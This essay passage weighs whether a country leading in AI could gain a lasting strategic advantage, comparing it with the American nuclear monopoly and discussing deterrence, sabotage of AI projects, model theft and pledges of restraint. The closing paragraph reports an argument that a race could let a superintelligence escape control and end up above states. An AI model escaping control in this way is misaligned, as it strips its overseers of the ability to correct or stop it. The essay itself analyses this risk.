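China already has nuclear weapons, so it starts in a stronger position than the Soviet Union did in 1945. A country leading in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could get its way everywhere and keep doing so indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this is possible, because the leading country would have to make retaliation bearable. It might need to find all of its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a near-perfect missile defence. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that human-level AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. AI can also help hide weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that could imitate a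 missile submarine and draw hunters away from the real one.

A rival might also sabotage the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable any project that threatens to give a rival a monopoly, and that the fear of this will deter such projects. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The attacks could escalate from hacking to destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its models have learned.

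Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Such a war could cut off most of the leader's supply of new chips.

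Theft is cheaper and less dangerous, although a stolen model would still need chips to run on. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects theft to get harder once AI systems do the research, because no human researcher would know the important secrets. That may be true of research methods, but the finished model is still a file that somebody could copy.

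### Why AI might differ from the bomb

The American nuclear monopoly is a weaker precedent for an AI lead than it first appears, especially if AI research accelerates. An AI that does research helps to design its successor, unlike a nuclear weapon. Countries can also use AI every day without starting a war, so a leader could keep gaining from it while its rivals had no single attack to deter. And a company can copy a new model onto all its suitable chips within days, while the United States took more than two years to accumulate 13 bombs.

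An AI lead is also harder to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable signal when somebody builds superintelligence, so a leader might not know how far ahead it was. Another difference is that private companies build AI and want to sell it abroad, whereas the US government owned the bomb.

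The leading country may not want to dominate others. In the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, which would give rivals less reason to attack first. Such a promise is hard to believe, because breaking it might bring enormous gains and a later president might have different aims. But if China expected to catch up within ten years, it would need to trust the promise only until then. A lead that both sides regard as temporary is therefore easier to bargain over than one that looks permanent.

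A leading country that rushed to use its temporary advantage could also lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race encourages both countries to cut corners on safety, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might be at the top of the hierarchy instead of a state.
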